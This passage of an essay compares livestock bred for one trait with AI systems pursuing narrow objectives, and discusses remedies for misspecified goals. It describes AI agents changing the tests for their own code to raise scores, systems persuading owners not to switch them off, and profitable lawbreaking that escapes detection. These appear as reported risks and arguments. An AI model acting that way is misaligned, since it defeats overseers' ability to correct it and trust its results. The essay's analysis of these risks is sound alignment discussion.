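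Their proof assumes that knowing the value of one kind of outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Human values are more regular than that, since someone who objects to murder in one village also objects to it in the next. A designer may therefore have to specify less than the proof implies.

### Animals bred for one trait

Breeding farm animals for growth or milk is close to a real test of pursuing a single objective. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed more than 100 studies of chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cows. The clearest damage was in poultry, which breeders had selected almost entirely for body weight. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens when they mated. Breeders switched to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for weight.

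One study compared a commercial strain of meat chickens from 1991 with a line descended from 1957 birds. By 42 days, 9.7% of the modern birds and 2.2% of the older line had died, and a disorder of the growing leg bone affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the older line. The two lines came from different populations, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Selection seems to have affected appetite too. Researchers could force day-old chicks from a light line to eat 150% more than they chose to, but could not get chicks from a heavy line to eat more than they already did.

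Similar problems remain. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* reports that meat chickens grow more than four times as fast as they did in the mid-twentieth century, and that their legs may be unable to adapt to the load. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production*, conclude that breeders who concentrated on growth neglected fertility, health and welfare.

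Rauw and colleagues explain the damage much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell might. An animal has limited food and energy, so if breeding directs more of them to growth, less remains for fighting disease or coping with stress. Traits outside the breeder's goal probably decline first.

That explanation has not held up well. In *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, Douhard and colleagues (2021) accept that the side effects are real, but found little evidence that highly productive animals use less energy to maintain their bodies. When breeders selected animals that needed less feed for the same output, the animals usually used less energy on maintenance, but they survived and reproduced just as well. Some side effects may instead arise because one gene affects several traits. If so, a society could lose something good that took no resources away from reproduction, because the genes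 behind it also had an effect that selection opposed.

Dairy cows provide the best evidence about repairing the damage, although the early studies disagreed. In one 20-year experiment, cows bred for high yield gave 10,814 kg of milk in a season and took 217 days to conceive after calving, while unselected cows gave 6,912 kg and took 74 days. But the comparison covered only 20 animals, and a larger experiment found no significant difference in how the time to conceive changed over the years.

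The overall trend is clearer in later reviews. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, selecting only for milk led to a marked fall in both genetic merit for fertility and actual fertility, although breeders had believed that good management would make up for any genetic loss.

The Nordic countries added fertility to their breeding index in 1994, and the genetic trend for fertility among their Holstein bulls rose, according to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*. American breeders also added fertility to their indexes, and *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* finds that genetic merit for fertility improved there over about 15 years. This happened even though genes explain only a few per cent of the variation in most fertility traits. Better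 management helped too. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that American pregnancy rates have risen faster since 2000 than genetic improvement alone would explain.

The main American index, net merit, combines all the breeding goals into one number, the animal's economic value, so the recovery is weaker evidence for breeding with several goals than it appears. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* lists many of the traits in the 2021 version, including udder infections, difficult births, the condition of feet and legs, and survival. The index includes fertility because an infertile cow costs money, much as childcare survives in the offspring example because infants need it, but it does not include a cow's boredom.

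Farm animals also differ from the imagined country in what they were selected for. Breeders selected for growth or milk, and the animals' ability to reproduce suffered. A country that selected for descendants would not breed people who could not mate or who died young, because the number of descendants depends on health and fertility. The chickens show that selection can damage traits it leaves out, but selecting for descendants leaves out far fewer traits than selecting for body weight.

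### Two lessons for AI

Writers on AI draw two lessons from cases like these and sometimes treat them as one. The first is that a machine that actually pursues a narrow goal will use up whatever the goal omits. The second is that selecting for a result does not necessarily produce a mind that wants that result. Natural selection, for example, favoured reproductive fitness throughout human history, yet people use contraception and few men donate sperm.

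*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how this gap arises. Taste, for example, acts as a proxy for selection, because an animal that dislikes bitter berries spits them out before they can poison it. Like any proxy, taste can fail to match what selection favours.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a similar point about machine learning in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. In practice, every system has limited capacity, learns from a limited sample of the world and stops training before it reaches the best possible solution, so it may not satisfy the goal its engineers wrote, although they often assume it does. A program trained to recognise insects in photographs may instead learn to look for leaves, and will then miss an insect on a bare table.

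Crowding out is a danger when training succeeds in giving a machine a narrow goal, but the other lesson is that training may not succeed. Selection, for example, never made fitness people's only goal, which is partly why they love music for its own sake. An engineer who has written a narrow goal might therefore be glad if the machine failed to adopt it, but the same failure should worry an engineer whose goal was good. Writing better goals helps only with crowding out, since even a perfect description of human values would be useless if the trained machine pursued something else.

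One objection to the training lesson is that fitness measures which variants left more copies and was never a target. The traits that raise it keep changing. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote may do best while their rivals are vulnerable. Once nearly all the bacteria have the antidote, making the poison is wasteful, and selection favours those that stop. By contrast, a program learning to play Go is rewarded for winning throughout its training. People's indifference to fitness may therefore be weak evidence about a machine that trains on one fixed target from the start.

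This objection weakens the comparison, but part of it still holds. Even without a goal, a process like selection can build drives that have one result in old conditions and another in new ones, as sexual desire does now that contraception exists. The new results need not be alien. The people who eradicated smallpox did something none of their distant ancestors had done, but an ancestor who had lost a child to disease would have understood why. If an AI system's behaviour changed only in that way, its makers might be content.

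### Whether selection would make AI selfish

AI systems might come to act for their own survival and spread even if nobody gave them that goal. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armies will select among AI systems much as nature selects among animals. Companies will copy the systems that bring in the most money. A system that must obey the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught breaking it, so it will generally do worse. A system that persuades its owners never to switch it off will last longer. Generations of AI systems could pass in minutes. A careful developer's kinder systems would lose to those of less careful rivals.

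Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that support altruism among humans, such as kinship and returning favours, might fail between humans and much more capable machines. This agrees with Millidge's claim that cooperation requires roughly equal power.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks relies on a minimal definition of natural selection, which requires only that individuals vary, that some do better than others and that offspring inherit the difference. Evolution can meet this definition and still work very differently from evolution in the wild. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. Engineers may also redesign a system completely instead of altering it slightly. Companies copy one another's improvements, so a useful trait does not stay in one line of descent.

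Boudry and Friederich think the breeding of domestic animals is a better comparison. People can select for docility and obedience, and even fierce competition between breeders need not produce aggressive animals. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

Farm breeding shows that selection under human control can serve human purposes, but breeders reliably get only the traits they select for. In work related to Muir's experiments, breeding from the best individual egg-layers produced hens that killed one another. A company that chose AI systems by their profits could likewise end up with systems that broke the law, even if nobody wanted that, as long as the lawbreaking was profitable and hard to detect. Human control would help only if the people choosing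 the systems could observe the behaviour they cared about.

Heylighen doubts that language models have such drives of their own. Living things must keep repairing and feeding themselves or die, and he thinks their values originated in that need. A language model produces text for other people and takes its goals from their requests, so he concludes that it has no motive to preserve itself, dominate anyone or compete for resources. It also absorbs human values from its training text. He thinks the real task is to make sure these systems apply those values intelligently.

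He also argues that no realistic machine could maximise a complete measure of value. Someone who buys a chair may care about its price, safety, comfort, beauty and effect on the environment, but has no exact way to score or weigh these, and there are soon too many possible combinations for a computer to check. This is a good argument against a perfect optimiser, but the program that ran the electricity grid only had to find a trick that its designers had missed.

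His account of where drives come from also leaves Hendrycks's main question open. Even if language models start without any wish to survive, companies may keep copying the ones that behave as if they had one. A system can also do harm without caring about itself. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of AI agents that changed the tests for their own code to get better scores. An agent needs only a strong focus on the task to do this.

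### Four remedies

The simplest way to protect a good is to add it to the objective, as the dairy breeders did with fertility. This works for goods that people remember to include and can measure. But if the planner in the 100-unit example valued food, care and courts equally and forgot music, music would still get nothing, and welfare would be about 17.3. The planner must also decide how much weight to give each good, and a small enough weight on music would hardly protect it.

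Constraints work differently. The planner still maximises offspring but must first give music and courts a fixed minimum.

| Rule | Food | Care | Music | Courts | Offspring | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring only | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Minimum of 4 | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 17.6 |
| Minimum of 16 | 34 | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 19.7 |
| Even split | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20.0 |

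The smaller minimum reduces the number of offspring by 8% and restores more than half of the lost welfare, because the first few units of a good add the most welfare. But rivals may not accept the same rule. If people who ignored it began as 1% of the population and had the full benefit of the extra offspring, they would make up half the population after about 55 generations.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter constraint, under which the machine must leave everything outside its objective unchanged, so any rise in its score is a real gain. But nobody knows how to write such a rule for unlisted features, and the rule would preserve existing injustices as well as existing music.

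Another option is to stop early. In the example of the company that ranked posts, the machine did some good before it did harm. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, limiting a machine's capabilities by the right amount gives a better result than having no useful machine, even if its goal contains very little information about what people want. They call this Goldilocks' law. But Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the point where a measure starts to fail before reaching it. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on how hard they optimise it.

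Developers often try to limit optimisation by penalising a system for departing too far from an earlier version of itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, because the system can then stay close to the earlier version and still get an enormous score without doing any more good.

The remaining remedy is to keep revising the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a series of incomplete goals can lead to the best result if each one trades off the good that people currently value most at the margin against the one they value least, and leaves the other goods unchanged. Suppose the country starts with 64 units of food, 16 of care, 16 of courts and 4 of music, which gives a welfare of 18. The planner gives the machine three instructions in turn, each covering only two goods. The first is to improve the balance of food and music,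 and the machine gives 34 units to each, which raises welfare to 19.7. It then balances food with care, at 25 each, which raises welfare to 19.8, and finally music with courts, also at 25 each, which raises it to 20.

This requires the planner to know what people value, check often enough and remain able to change the instructions. It would be impossible if a machine resisted correction. It is also harder when the process is slow. Rauw and colleagues estimated that a new breeding programme takes five to ten years to change commercial animals, and human generations are much longer than cow generations.

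Correcting the goal also requires that somebody still wants what it left out. Dairy farmers noticed the fall in fertility because it cost them money. In the country of contented drain-diggers, nobody would miss music, so nobody would think of adding it back.
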